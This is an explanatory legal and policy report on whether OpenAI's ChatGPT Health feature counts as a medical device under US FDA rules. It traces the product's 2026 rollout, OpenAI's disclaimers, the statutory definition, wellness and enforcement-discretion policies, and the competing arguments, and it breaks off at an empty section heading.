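# ChatGPT Health and medical-device regulation: what "not intended for diagnosis" does in law and in use

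## What ChatGPT Health is and what makes software a medical device

ChatGPT Health is a feature of ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. It lets users link hospital records, laboratory results and data from a phone or smartwatch to the chatbot, which can then use them in its answers. OpenAI announced the feature in January 2026, opened it to adults in the United States in July, and has since called it "Health in ChatGPT". The company says the feature supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

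That last phrase matters legally because American law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. Devices fall under the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can demand evidence before a company sells them. The FDA has not authorized ChatGPT Health as a device. One view is that it needs no authorization because it only gives people information. Another is that it is already a device, whatever OpenAI calls it. A third is that the existing rules don't suit generative AI (AI that composes new text or images in reply to open-ended requests), which needs its own device rules.

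### The product announced in January 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026) announced a separate space inside ChatGPT for health conversations, files and connected apps. ChatGPT could use context from ordinary chats in this space, but nothing in it, including its "memories" (the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user for later conversations), carried over to ordinary chats. If someone raised a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving to the health space.

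Users could import medical records through b.well, a company that connects to American health providers, and movement and sleep data through Apple Health, the iPhone's health-data app. They could also connect commercial apps, including MyFitnessPal for nutrition, Function for laboratory tests and Weight Watchers for meal ideas for people on GLP-1 drugs. At first, OpenAI admitted a small group of early users and put everyone else on a waitlist. It excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and offered the link to medical records only in the United States.

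OpenAI named modest uses for ChatGPT Health: understanding recent test results, preparing for a doctor's appointment, getting advice on diet and exercise, and comparing insurance options based on past use of care. One of its sample questions was "How's my cholesterol trending?" OpenAI also said that more than 260 physicians had helped shape how the product responds, including how urgently it encourages users to see a clinician. HealthBench, the company's own test of health answers, rewards "appropriate escalation of care". Clinicians call this kind of judgment triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where. OpenAI had trained and tested for triage but did not list it among the product's uses.

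In its disclaimer, OpenAI wrote that Health was meant to add to medical care rather than take its place, and that it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." It said Health would instead help with everyday questions and with patterns over time, "not just moments of illness", wording that still includes moments of illness. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) described Health the same day as a product that would stop short of formal diagnoses.

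OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* (2026), a help page from the waitlist period, described the product differently, as "for personal wellness". OpenAI used the phrase while explaining why HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law that binds hospitals and insurers, does not cover a consumer product. But "wellness" is also a term in device regulation. The FDA does not regulate general wellness products as devices if they are low-risk and meant only to encourage a healthy lifestyle.

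### The July launch and what followed

OpenAI ended the US waitlist on 23 July 2026. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the feature was open to logged-in users aged 18 and over in the United States, on the web and Apple's mobile devices, with free and paid personal plans. OpenAI also ended the separation, so ChatGPT could now draw on connected records in any conversation with the user's permission. It might compare a new laboratory result with earlier ones, or take a dietary restriction into account when someone asks for a restaurant.

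OpenAI's reason was that people who had the feature held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* quotes a member of the product team who told reporters that more than 70% of the users were still having health conversations in the main chat. The first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people, and OpenAI gave neither the number of testers nor the period. Both figures suggest that people did not separate their medical questions from their other questions, and OpenAI stopped asking them to.

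The product has changed since January. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that on 14 September the default changed for new connections, so that ChatGPT now uses the data whenever it is relevant and asks only before sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. According to OpenAI, more than 70% of Health users had already turned the prompts off. From 28 September, users could select a chart or a record and get an explanation of it. The current help page, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), also describes "proactive updates", which ChatGPT may provide when new medical records arrive or when it detects a new trend in a user's Apple Health data. This is a considerable change from the January product, because telling users about a change in their data when they haven't asked is closer to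 monitoring than explaining a cholesterol result on request.

ChatGPT Health reached Android phones in November (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*). According to the release notes of 19 November, OpenAI also extended it to the desktop app and to "dots", its always-on agents, which can use health data to offer reminders and suggestions (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*). In a new privacy notice of the same date, OpenAI lists the symptoms users report among the information it collects (*Health Privacy Notice*, 2026). It also reserves the right to improve its models with conversations that refer to connected data, depending on the user's settings, which it had ruled out in July whatever the settings.

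### The wording of the disclaimers

The July post does not repeat the January sentence on diagnosis. In it, OpenAI wrote of "supporting, not replacing, the care you receive from medical professionals", warned that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and encouraged people to discuss medical decisions with their provider. But according to Fierce Healthcare, executives stressed at the press briefing that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis and treatment, and Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, repeated this after a reporter asked about a lawsuit over the chatbot's medical advice.

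The sentence about diagnosis has been somewhere in OpenAI's public material throughout, so its omission from the July launch post does not show a change of position. Someone who read only that post, however, would not have seen it. The January announcement, which includes the sentence, is still online, with an added notice that it covers the launch and a link to the July update. The help page for the January version said "support, not replace" and nothing about diagnosis. The current help page keeps that phrase, adds that Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and sends anyone with urgent symptoms to immediate professional help.

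OpenAI's contract terms are broader. Under "Medical Use", its *Service terms* (2026), in the version of 13 November, say that nothing the company offers is "intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". They also make the customer responsible for complying with the law in any medical use. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* had already quoted the "intended for use" wording from the fine print in the week of the January announcement.

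OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January, go further. Users agree not to rely on output as a substitute for professional advice. They also agree not to use output about someone to make decisions that could affect that person legally or materially, including medical decisions. The other examples include credit, housing and employment, so OpenAI probably had lenders and employers in mind. But the clause does not exempt medical decisions people make about themselves, and on its face it covers a user who skips an appointment because ChatGPT's output described their blood test as unremarkable.

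Since 29 October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have barred users from seeking "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* reported OpenAI's response to the resulting headlines, which was that the rule was not new, that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice, and that it would continue to help people understand health information. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treated the clause as a way to shift responsibility to users.

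Ten weeks after that policy update, OpenAI announced a product built to tailor answers to one person's records. The policy and the product are consistent only if personalized information, which OpenAI offers, can be distinguished in practice from personalized advice, which its users may not seek without a professional. OpenAI does not explain how to distinguish them in any of these documents.

### The legal definition of a device

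The definition stands in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main statute that the FDA enforces. It opens with a list of physical things (instruments, machines, implants and so on) and "other similar or related" articles. As the guide *What is a Medical Device?* sets it out, an article from that list can qualify in any of three ways:

- an official American compendium of medicines, the National Formulary or the United States Pharmacopeia, recognizes it;
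- it is intended for use in diagnosing disease or other conditions, or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease;
- it is intended to affect the structure or any function of the body.

A device must also not achieve its main purpose through chemical action or metabolism, a condition that separates devices from drugs.

The middle item matters most for health software. It lists five purposes joined by "or", so one is enough. OpenAI's disclaimer mentions diagnosis and treatment but not cure, mitigation or prevention. OpenAI may well mean the phrase as shorthand for the whole list, but a product can be a device without diagnosing or treating anything.

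Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, which is the purpose the law attributes to its maker, so identical objects can be classified differently. A flat wooden stick is a device if it is sold as a tongue depressor but not if it is sold for ice lollies. In training material, the FDA tells manufacturers to settle the product's general purpose, the disease or condition it addresses and the patients it is for. It then warns that a product "labeled, promoted or used" in a way that meets the definition will be regulated as a device. The word "used" covers more than the maker's own statements, and how much more is one of the main points in dispute.

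The statute's lists do not include software, but the FDA has long treated some software as a device, even when it runs on an ordinary phone or computer. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the agency's authority extends only to software *functions* that meet the definition. One function of ChatGPT can therefore be a device even if ChatGPT as a whole is not.

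In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software function from the definition of a device. It excluded software for administering a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle with no link to disease, keeping electronic patient records, and storing, transferring or displaying certain data and results. It also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that gives recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Among other conditions, those recommendations must go to a health care professional who can independently review the basis for them. In FDA Law Blog's *Flowcharts Is my Software a Medical Device* (2022), a developer first asks whether the function has one of the five purposes. If it has none, it is probably not a device. Otherwise the developer goes through the exclusions.

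Parts of ChatGPT Health seem easy to place in this scheme. Showing a user last year's laboratory results looks like display. Recommending a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner, as ChatGPT does in a screen in the July post, looks like lifestyle. Explaining what an abnormal result may mean for a particular user is harder to place, because the exclusion for decision support covers advice to professionals and the people asking here are patients.

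OpenAI evidently knows these conditions well. It sells hospitals a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. In the service terms, it tells those customers to exercise independent professional judgment, not to rely "primarily or solely" on the output, and not to use the product to analyze medical images, ECG waveforms or genomic sequences. These limits closely follow the statutory exclusion, which also does not cover software that analyzes images or such signals. The consumer product has no equivalent exclusion, and OpenAI relies on a general statement of purpose for it.

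### Risk classes and routes to market

Once a product meets the definition of a medical device, the next step in FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* is to find a classification that fits it. SC CTSI's *Class I Devices*, a university guide for researchers, explains that the three classes reflect how much control the FDA needs to assure safety and effectiveness. Class I is for low-risk devices, Class II for moderate-risk devices and Class III for high-risk devices. Intended use helps determine both whether a product is a device and which class it belongs to.

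Makers of devices in every class have some duties in common, including registering with the FDA, reporting adverse events and running a quality system. What they must do before selling varies, and the Congressional Research Service describes three routes:

- **510(k) notification**, the usual one for moderate-risk devices. The maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, in its intended use, its technology and its tested performance. Permission by this route is called clearance.
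- **De Novo classification**, for a device of low or moderate risk that is new in kind.
- **Premarket approval**, for Class III, which requires clinical evidence.

The FDA judges a device as it exists at one point in time, and later changes generally need another submission. Since 2022, Congress has let makers file a plan of expected changes, and a change that follows the plan does not need another submission.

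By its count, the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices through these routes by June 2026, most of them by 510(k) and most in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

### "Not a device", "a device left alone" and "an authorized device"

The law distinguishes between kinds of health apps that lack FDA permission, though news reports tend to call them all "unregulated". If a function is *not a device*, the FDA has no authority over it under device law. The maker doesn't have to register with the agency, report to it or give it evidence, and normally decides without asking anyone that the function is not a device.

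*A device left alone* is a product that meets, or may meet, the definition of a device, but against which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. The agency calls this enforcement discretion and announces it in guidance for whole types of product, such as certain mobile medical apps. Such a product looks the same to a customer as one that is not a device, but its maker is in a weaker position, because guidance does not bind the FDA and the agency can withdraw it without a new act of Congress.

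An *authorized device* is a product that the FDA has reviewed for a specific intended use and allowed on the market by one of the three routes. A product that needs this authorization is being sold unlawfully if it doesn't have it and no policy of enforcement discretion covers it.

The FDA has not authorized ChatGPT Health. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that the agency did not appear to have authorized any device built on generative AI. The nearest thing to an authorization was a "breakthrough designation", which the FDA gave in March to an app for patients from a company called RecovryAI. The designation brings closer contact with the agency and a faster review, but not permission to sell. The public record does not show that the FDA has refused ChatGPT Health or that OpenAI has ever applied. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because the FDA generally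 does not publish pending or failed applications. The FDA has also not published a decision that the product falls outside the definition of a medical device, so for now its status rests on OpenAI's own account of what it is for.

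## The case for leaving ChatGPT Health outside device regulation

Some people think ChatGPT Health should stay outside device regulation. Their policy argument is that medical care in the United States is scarce and hurried, and that the FDA would do more harm than good by holding back a cheap tool for understanding medical information. Their legal argument is that ChatGPT Health either isn't a device or is a kind the FDA has chosen not to regulate. The policy argument applies to everything the product does. The legal argument is strong for advice on sleep and exercise, but much weaker when ChatGPT interprets a user's own medical records.

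### Scarce and hurried care

In *ChatGPT Health and what AI can do for a broken system*, published on the day of the January announcement, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo described her hospital stay a year earlier. A resident had prescribed the usual antibiotic for an infection, and a nurse was ready to give it. Simo had already uploaded many of her records to ChatGPT, so she asked it whether she should take the drug given her history. ChatGPT warned that the drug could reactivate a serious infection she'd had a couple of years before. The resident was relieved, and explained that she had about five minutes per patient on her rounds and that the hospital's records weren't organized to make such a risk clear.

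Simo thinks gaps like this are normal. She has seen more than 20 specialists for one chronic illness, and each looked at a handful of symptoms. She writes that only 16% of physicians fully exchanged and integrated electronic patient information in 2021. Since 2010, an average of ten rural hospitals a year have closed or moved away from inpatient care. Simo accepts that AI doesn't replace expert care, but thinks it helps "when seeing a doctor isn't feasible". She thinks it could let many families deal with a problem early instead of waiting until it seems serious.

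OpenAI's Ashley Alexander made the same case at the July launch. Fierce Healthcare reported that she said the average American appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and patients often have to make sense of fragmented information alone. When a reporter asked about the lawsuit over ChatGPT's medical advice, she replied that hundreds of millions of people already look for health information online every day. In her view, blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies matters and could keep people from a tool that would help them.

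This argument has force because people who use ChatGPT often have no doctor to ask instead, so a regulator that considers only the harm a chatbot causes will miss the harm people suffer without one. If the FDA held the product back, someone whose blood results arrive on a Friday night, three weeks before an appointment, would still not get a physician's explanation. That person would search the web, ask a relative or wait.

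OpenAI's figures support the argument less well than its stories do. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, defined as 8am to 5pm. But clinic hours make up only 38% of the week, or 27% if weekends don't count. Questions spread evenly around the clock would give much the same result, so the figure doesn't show that people turn to ChatGPT because clinics are closed. OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health care messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. It counts billions a week worldwide, so these places account for a very small part of the product's use.

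The report also describes Ayrin Santoso, whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family attributed this to fatigue, but when Santoso entered the symptoms, ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke. Her mother then measured her blood pressure and went to hospital. ChatGPT was of real benefit here, as it was with Simo's antibiotic, but in both cases it helped someone decide about treatment or urgency, which goes well beyond reading up on a subject.

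### Makary, the market and consumer choice

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced two revised guidance documents on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* reported an interview that day in which Makary said companies could offer a device or software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, as long as they didn't call it "medical grade". He didn't want people changing their medicines based on an estimate. He said the FDA was "not going to outrun that lion" when it came to products "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google". He said the agency would promote these products and "guard against major safety concerns", but would not shut one down over a single inaccurate result.

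MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also quotes Makary as saying that nothing substitutes for a clinician's judgment, "but we can fight bad ideas with more ideas". This is the usual defense of free speech, and it treats a chatbot's answer as an opinion the user can weigh against others. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Makary did see a need for review where AI output automatically triggers a medical intervention, such as a change in ventilator settings, but ChatGPT Health does not do this.

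Makary wanted to "let the market decide" on products that make no medical-grade claims, and the libertarian magazine Reason took the same view that month in *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win*. The article lists the ChatGPT Health waitlist among the innovations that followed the new guidance, together with Doctronic, which uses AI to renew prescriptions in Utah for $4. Reason argues that competition should determine which tools succeed, that consumers want access to diagnostics, and that prices will fall if the FDA stays out of the way. It quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, on an estimate that widespread use of AI could save 5% to 10% of American health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year. That estimate covers AI in all of health care, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot for patients.

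The competition argument also has a gap. Makary described a market in which doctors choose the products they recommend to patients. Users sign up for ChatGPT Health without needing a doctor's recommendation, and many can't tell a sound medical answer from a plausible wrong one. Competition for such users may reward speed and a reassuring tone as much as accuracy.

The interview is limited evidence of the FDA's position. What a commissioner says on television does not bind the agency, and Makary was talking about ChatGPT in general, a day before OpenAI announced a feature that connects it to medical records. The two documents he was promoting are also narrower than his remark, since one covers software for health professionals and the other covers wellness products. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document mentions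 artificial intelligence.

Makary resigned as FDA commissioner on 12 May after what Perrone and Kim (2026), in *Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief*, call a "rocky tenure". ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) reports that Kyle Diamantas then served as acting commissioner until 30 November, when the administration gave the post to Sara Brenner, also on an acting basis. In August, under Diamantas, the FDA published a discussion paper on how to evaluate medical devices built on generative AI. The paper concerns products that are devices, so it doesn't contradict Makary's position on products that only provide information. But the agency evidently expects some generative AI to need its review.

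### General information is not a device

The legal argument has a main position and two fallbacks. If ChatGPT Health only gives general information, it isn't a device. If some of its functions go further, they may still be lifestyle functions under the general wellness policy. And if a function is a device after all, it may be a kind for which the FDA has said it won't enforce the rules.

The argument about general information starts from intended use. The publisher of a medical encyclopedia explains what an underactive thyroid does, but does not intend the book to diagnose a particular reader. A search engine directs people to pages others wrote for the public. In both cases, readers decide whether the information applies to them. On this view, ChatGPT is a reference work that people can question in ordinary language, and it would be odd to regulate it more strictly than the books and websites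 it was trained on.

Business groups want the FDA to respect this boundary in any new rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to the August paper, supports the FDA's general approach to risk but adds that "device" should not include software functions outside the statutory definition. The Chamber's members include companies that build the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

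Much of what people can ask ChatGPT Health fits this description. It can explain a term in a doctor's letter, how a colonoscopy works or what an insurance deductible is without knowing anything about the user. The comparison with a book no longer holds once the user connects medical records, which OpenAI says can include medications. If the user then asks about a new kidney result, ChatGPT can compare it with last year's, identify a drug that affects the kidneys and explain what the result and the drug may mean together, which the reader of an encyclopedia has to work out alone.

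A defender could argue that people also type their own test results into search engines, and that explaining a result is not the same as diagnosing a disease. This argument is fair as long as ChatGPT explains only what the test measures and what range is normal. It is weaker when the conversation turns to the likely cause of the result. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's reason for offering the feature, which was that answers become "more relevant and useful" when they draw on the user's own health information.

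### The general wellness policy

The second position relies on a policy that the FDA revised on the day of Makary's interview. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency does not intend to examine whether a qualifying product is a device, or whether it follows the device rules if it is one. To qualify, a product must have a purpose limited to general wellness and pose a low risk to users and other people.

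A general wellness use either promotes fitness, sleep, a healthy weight or relaxation without referring to any disease, or links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease. In the second case, the link must be generally accepted, and the maker may claim only that healthy choices "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), lifestyle software with no link to disease falls under the exclusion that Congress made in 2016, while software that refers to a chronic disease depends on enforcement discretion.

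The risk test is mostly about physical danger. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without specific controls. The FDA mentions inaccuracy in an example about software that records workouts, but doesn't count it against a product that makes no disease claims. A chatbot that gives inaccurate advice about how much sleep people need would therefore pass.

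These two tests predate the FDA's January revision, which opened the policy to wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation without piercing the skin. In July 2025, the agency had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wearable, saying that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the revised policy, as Ropes & Gray read it, the status of such a wearable depends on how the company advertises and promotes it. Gonzalez and Newberger call this a "pendulum swing" and find it unusual that the FDA made such large changes without seeking public comment. The new approach suits OpenAI because it gives more weight to what a company claims for a product and less to what the measurement is normally for.

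But the FDA attached conditions. A wearable can show values and trends and relate them to sleep, activity, stress or recovery. It can also tell users that seeing a health professional could be helpful when a reading falls outside the range for wellness use. This notice cannot name a disease, call the reading abnormal, include a clinical threshold or recommend treatment. The product also cannot provide ongoing alerts for managing a disease.

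ChatGPT Health's advice on sleep and exercise fits the policy well. Its suggestion of an after-dinner walk is ordinary fitness advice, and a chart of someone's sleep over a month shows the kind of trend the FDA expressly allows. Even the "proactive updates" about Apple Health data could qualify if OpenAI worded them carefully.

The FDA's conditions work badly for abnormal blood tests. Suppose a user's hemoglobin A1c, which measures average blood sugar over recent months, is 6.8%, and the user asks what that means. A useful answer would say that the result is above normal, that doctors usually diagnose diabetes from 6.5%, and that the user should see a doctor to confirm it. That answer calls the result abnormal, gives a clinical threshold and names a disease. An answer within the FDA's conditions could say little more than that it may help to talk to a professional. Gonzalez and Newberger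 expect confusion when a wearable sends people to a doctor without telling them why. The confusion would be worse with a laboratory result, because the user has asked what the result means.

The FDA may have written those conditions for products with sensors, whereas ChatGPT Health only reads what a laboratory has already measured. Even so, the first test requires that the maker intend the product *only* for wellness, and explaining a result in the diabetic range goes beyond that. A stronger argument for leaving ChatGPT Health outside device regulation is that Congress excluded software functions, not whole products, so advice about walking stays outside device law whatever else ChatGPT does. That argument does not cover the explanation of the blood test. The revised policy also does not address AI specifically, and the Congressional Research Service notes that questions remain about how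 it applies to generative AI.

### Devices the FDA leaves alone

The last position applies even if some functions are devices. The FDA lists 19 kinds of software for which it exercises enforcement discretion because they pose a lower risk. One kind uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to give users a list of possible conditions and advice on when to consult a professional. Another uses a questionnaire about symptoms to recommend the most suitable type of health care facility.

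These two entries are the best legal support for this view. Listing possible conditions comes close to diagnosis, and recommending a facility is triage, yet the FDA is willing to let patients use software for both on their own. If ChatGPT does the same job, its defenders can reasonably ask why it should be regulated more strictly than an older symptom checker.

Other parts of the product match entries for software that compares vital signs over time, helps people with prediabetes eat better or move more, or reports on drug interactions and safety using a patient's age, sex, current diagnosis and medications. Simo's question about the antibiotic was close to this last kind, although the answer also depended on a past illness. The FDA adds that the list is not exhaustive and may not cover other "unique and innovative" software.

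Even so, an open-ended conversation that draws on someone's records is not plainly a "checklist". A checklist has fixed questions, so a reviewer can read all of them and every result they lead to. That isn't possible with ChatGPT Health, because users write whatever they like, the software decides what to ask next, and the answer may depend on a laboratory result the user never mentioned. The only dated entry on the list is from August 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT came out, so the FDA probably had much simpler programs in mind.

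According to the FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online guide for developers, the agency intends to leave alone software that coaches people with conditions such as diabetes or hypertension without suggesting specific treatments. Its oversight is likely to focus on software that performs "patient-specific analysis" and gives users specific outputs for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. ChatGPT seems to fit that description if it reads a user's results and names the probable cause. But the FDA's examples are programs that plan radiation therapy or help detect disease in medical images, which are very different from a chatbot. The agency encourages makers of patient-specific software to contact it to find out which requirements apply.

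A defender might say that risk should matter more than format. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions and knows what medicines someone takes could well direct people to the right care more often than a checklist does, and OpenAI cites its own test results to support this. But a company that relies on enforcement discretion doesn't have to submit any evidence to the FDA. The policy behind the list may also change, since the agency's device center planned to reissue it as a draft in 2026, according to Ropes & Gray.

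OpenAI does not argue that all consumer health AI should escape review. In its January report, it asked for a clear regulatory pathway for "AI medical devices for consumer use", and objected that the FDA's disease-by-disease approach could require a company to supply data on every potential disease. In *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a policy paper from April, OpenAI asks the FDA to clarify when AI systems fall outside device regulation, and accepts review for "higher-risk systems intended for diagnosis or treatment". It does not count ChatGPT Health among those systems.

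## The case that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a May 2026 essay by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that OpenAI can't decide for itself whether ChatGPT Health needs FDA review, because the product already meets the legal definition of a device. Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center published the essay. Martin was a student fellow at the center, and Peile was a second-year law student with a master's degree in AI, so the essay has no authority beyond its reasoning.

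Martin and Peile worry about false reassurance. Someone with a lingering cough might ask ChatGPT instead of paying for an appointment, read that the cough is probably nothing, and wait. People with little money have a particular reason to believe that answer.

Martin and Peile's legal argument has three premises. One diagnostic function is enough to bring a product under FDA regulation. A maker's disclaimer is only one piece of evidence about what the product is for. A design that does nothing to stop people from seeking a diagnosis shows that the maker intends them to seek one. They conclude that the intended use of ChatGPT Health "encompasses symptom-based diagnosis and referral", and that the FDA should have to act.

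### One diagnostic function among many

One function can be enough to give the FDA authority, but under the 2016 Cures Act that authority does not extend to the whole product, contrary to what Martin and Peile think. When a product combines functions, the FDA "shall not regulate" a software function that falls outside the device definition, even if another function in the same product is a device. The agency may assess the non-device function only for its effect on the safety and effectiveness of the device function.

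The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product", so software that stores, transfers and analyzes data has three functions. This definition works well when a product has separable parts. According to Innolitics' *2020 FDA Guidance* (2020), a transcript of the same document, the FDA wants makers to separate the device function from the rest "to the extent possible" and to check whether functions share code, data or an output screen.

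ChatGPT is hard to divide in this way. The same model gives exercise advice and explains blood tests, sometimes in the same reply, and OpenAI no longer keeps health conversations in a separate space. When a maker can't separate the functions, the FDA expects it to explain how they depend on each other and to include those dependencies in its hazard analysis. A review of one function could therefore require OpenAI to account for much of ChatGPT.

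ChatGPT differs from a phone running a medical app because it composes the answers itself. This weakens an argument OpenAI could make, that ChatGPT is a general-purpose computing platform like a phone. The FDA doesn't regulate such a platform just because a medical app runs on it, though it may assess how the platform affects the app.

The FDA also does not intend to review a function it normally leaves alone just because another function in the same product is under review. If ChatGPT's questions about symptoms qualified for the leniency the FDA shows to symptom checklists, they would keep it even while the FDA reviewed other parts of the product. Congress preserved the agency's discretion not to enforce the rules against any device. When Martin and Peile write that the FDA "should be obligated" to act, they mean that the law ought to require it.

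### The disclaimer and the missing barriers

FDA regulations support the premise that a disclaimer is only one piece of evidence. The agency may also consider a product's design, how the maker distributes it and what the maker knows about its actual use. That knowledge counts for less than Martin and Peile suggest. The law firm Mintz (2023) concluded that knowing people use a chatbot for medical advice doesn't make it a device unless the company promotes or encourages that use. Martin and Peile's argument therefore depends heavily on design.

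They argue that if ChatGPT Health lacks guardrails against people seeking medical advice, that lack is an intentional feature of its design. They point out that OpenAI's advertising mentions no such safeguards, but they don't report testing the product. EMARKETER, a market research firm, reported on a study of chatbots more generally, in which 26% of answers to medical queries carried a warning in 2022 and 1% did in 2025. The researchers didn't count simple advice to see a doctor as a warning, and the models they tested are older than ChatGPT Health.

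A missing barrier is also weak evidence of intention, since a medical encyclopedia has no barriers either. Martin and Peile contrast ChatGPT Health with the medical website WebMD, which doesn't tailor its content to a user's records. The law firm Epstein Becker Green makes the same comparison and adds that a long conversation with a chatbot can feel like consulting a professional. The difference is real, but it comes from features OpenAI built, so it doesn't strengthen the argument from missing barriers.

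OpenAI connected the product to medical records, and according to Epstein Becker Green it had physicians review more than 600,000 model outputs during development. It also trained the product to judge how urgently a user should see a clinician, which is hardly possible without assessing symptoms. These deliberate choices are stronger evidence of the product's purpose than the lack of a block. Even so, a company that expects people to describe chest pain to its chatbot should make sure the chatbot tells them to call an ambulance, whatever the product is for. If the FDA treated training a product to judge urgency as proof of a diagnostic purpose, it would discourage makers from doing it.

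### More senior lawyers

*Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026), an article for the legal news service Law360, includes interviews with several senior lawyers. Christopher Robertson, a professor at Boston University, said the FDA was giving companies "carte blanche" although Congress had been "quite clear" about the agency's authority. Daniel Aaron of the University of Utah said the exceptions Congress made for some software "don't apply to autonomous AI". Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois, however, thought many chatbots marketed for wellness might fall outside FDA oversight, and that without better guidance it was hard to predict which products would count as devices. The FDA declined to comment on whether AI doctor chatbots fall under federal regulation.

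These lawyers were discussing health chatbots in general. The product Aaron and Robertson have examined most closely is Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah. In *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (2026), they quote a description of it as "a comprehensive medical assessment" modeled on a licensed physician's decisions. The consumer group Public Citizen cites a New England Journal of Medicine article that concluded Doctronic's chatbot "should probably be considered a device". In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025), Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues take a similar view of chatbots that act as therapists.

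Doctronic is easier to classify as a medical device than ChatGPT Health. Renewing a prescription is part of treatment, and Doctronic offers its system for that purpose, whereas OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not for treatment. The senior lawyers therefore support the general claim that a consumer chatbot can be a device, but leave open whether ChatGPT Health is one.

### The exclusion for decision support

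A stronger argument, which Martin and Peile don't make, comes from the Cures Act's exclusion for clinical decision support. That exclusion applies only if the software meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it reads them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January.

**The software must not analyze medical images or certain signals.** Software may analyze a single glucose result from a laboratory, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a "pattern", and software that analyzes it for a medical purpose remains a device. The FDA also treats ordinary pictures as medical images when software analyzes them for a medical purpose, which would include a phone photo of a mole. ChatGPT Health could meet this criterion when it explains a cholesterol result but fail it when it looks for illness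 in a month of heart-rate data.

**The software must work with medical information.** This includes a patient's symptoms, test results and discharge summaries, as well as clinical guidelines and published studies. Connected hospital records clearly qualify. The model's general knowledge may not, because the FDA expects information from outside the patient's record to be independently verified, and language models learn from huge amounts of text that nobody has checked in this way.

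**Its recommendations must go to a health care professional.** The FDA uses this term for someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care. ChatGPT Health advises the public, so it does not meet this requirement.

**The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation.** This is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software. The FDA recommends explaining the software's inputs, method, underlying data and validation results in plain language. Software for urgent decisions fails this test because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. At a public meeting in March, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said software that uses a large language model may pass if it makes such a review possible (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), an article on liability for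 AI misdiagnosis, argues instead that the real basis of an answer is a calculation of probabilities that no clinician can usefully inspect, and that the explanation a model gives afterwards is only more output. This dispute matters for the product OpenAI sells to hospitals, but the consumer product has no professional to review its recommendations.

Congress was more lenient toward decision-support software for professionals, and Becker (2026), in *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down*, points out that the exclusion does not extend to software used by patients or the general public. The trade press, however, initially saw the risk in professional use. Two days after the January announcement, McCarty (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that such use could bring OpenAI under the FDA.

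### Recommendations to patients and caregivers

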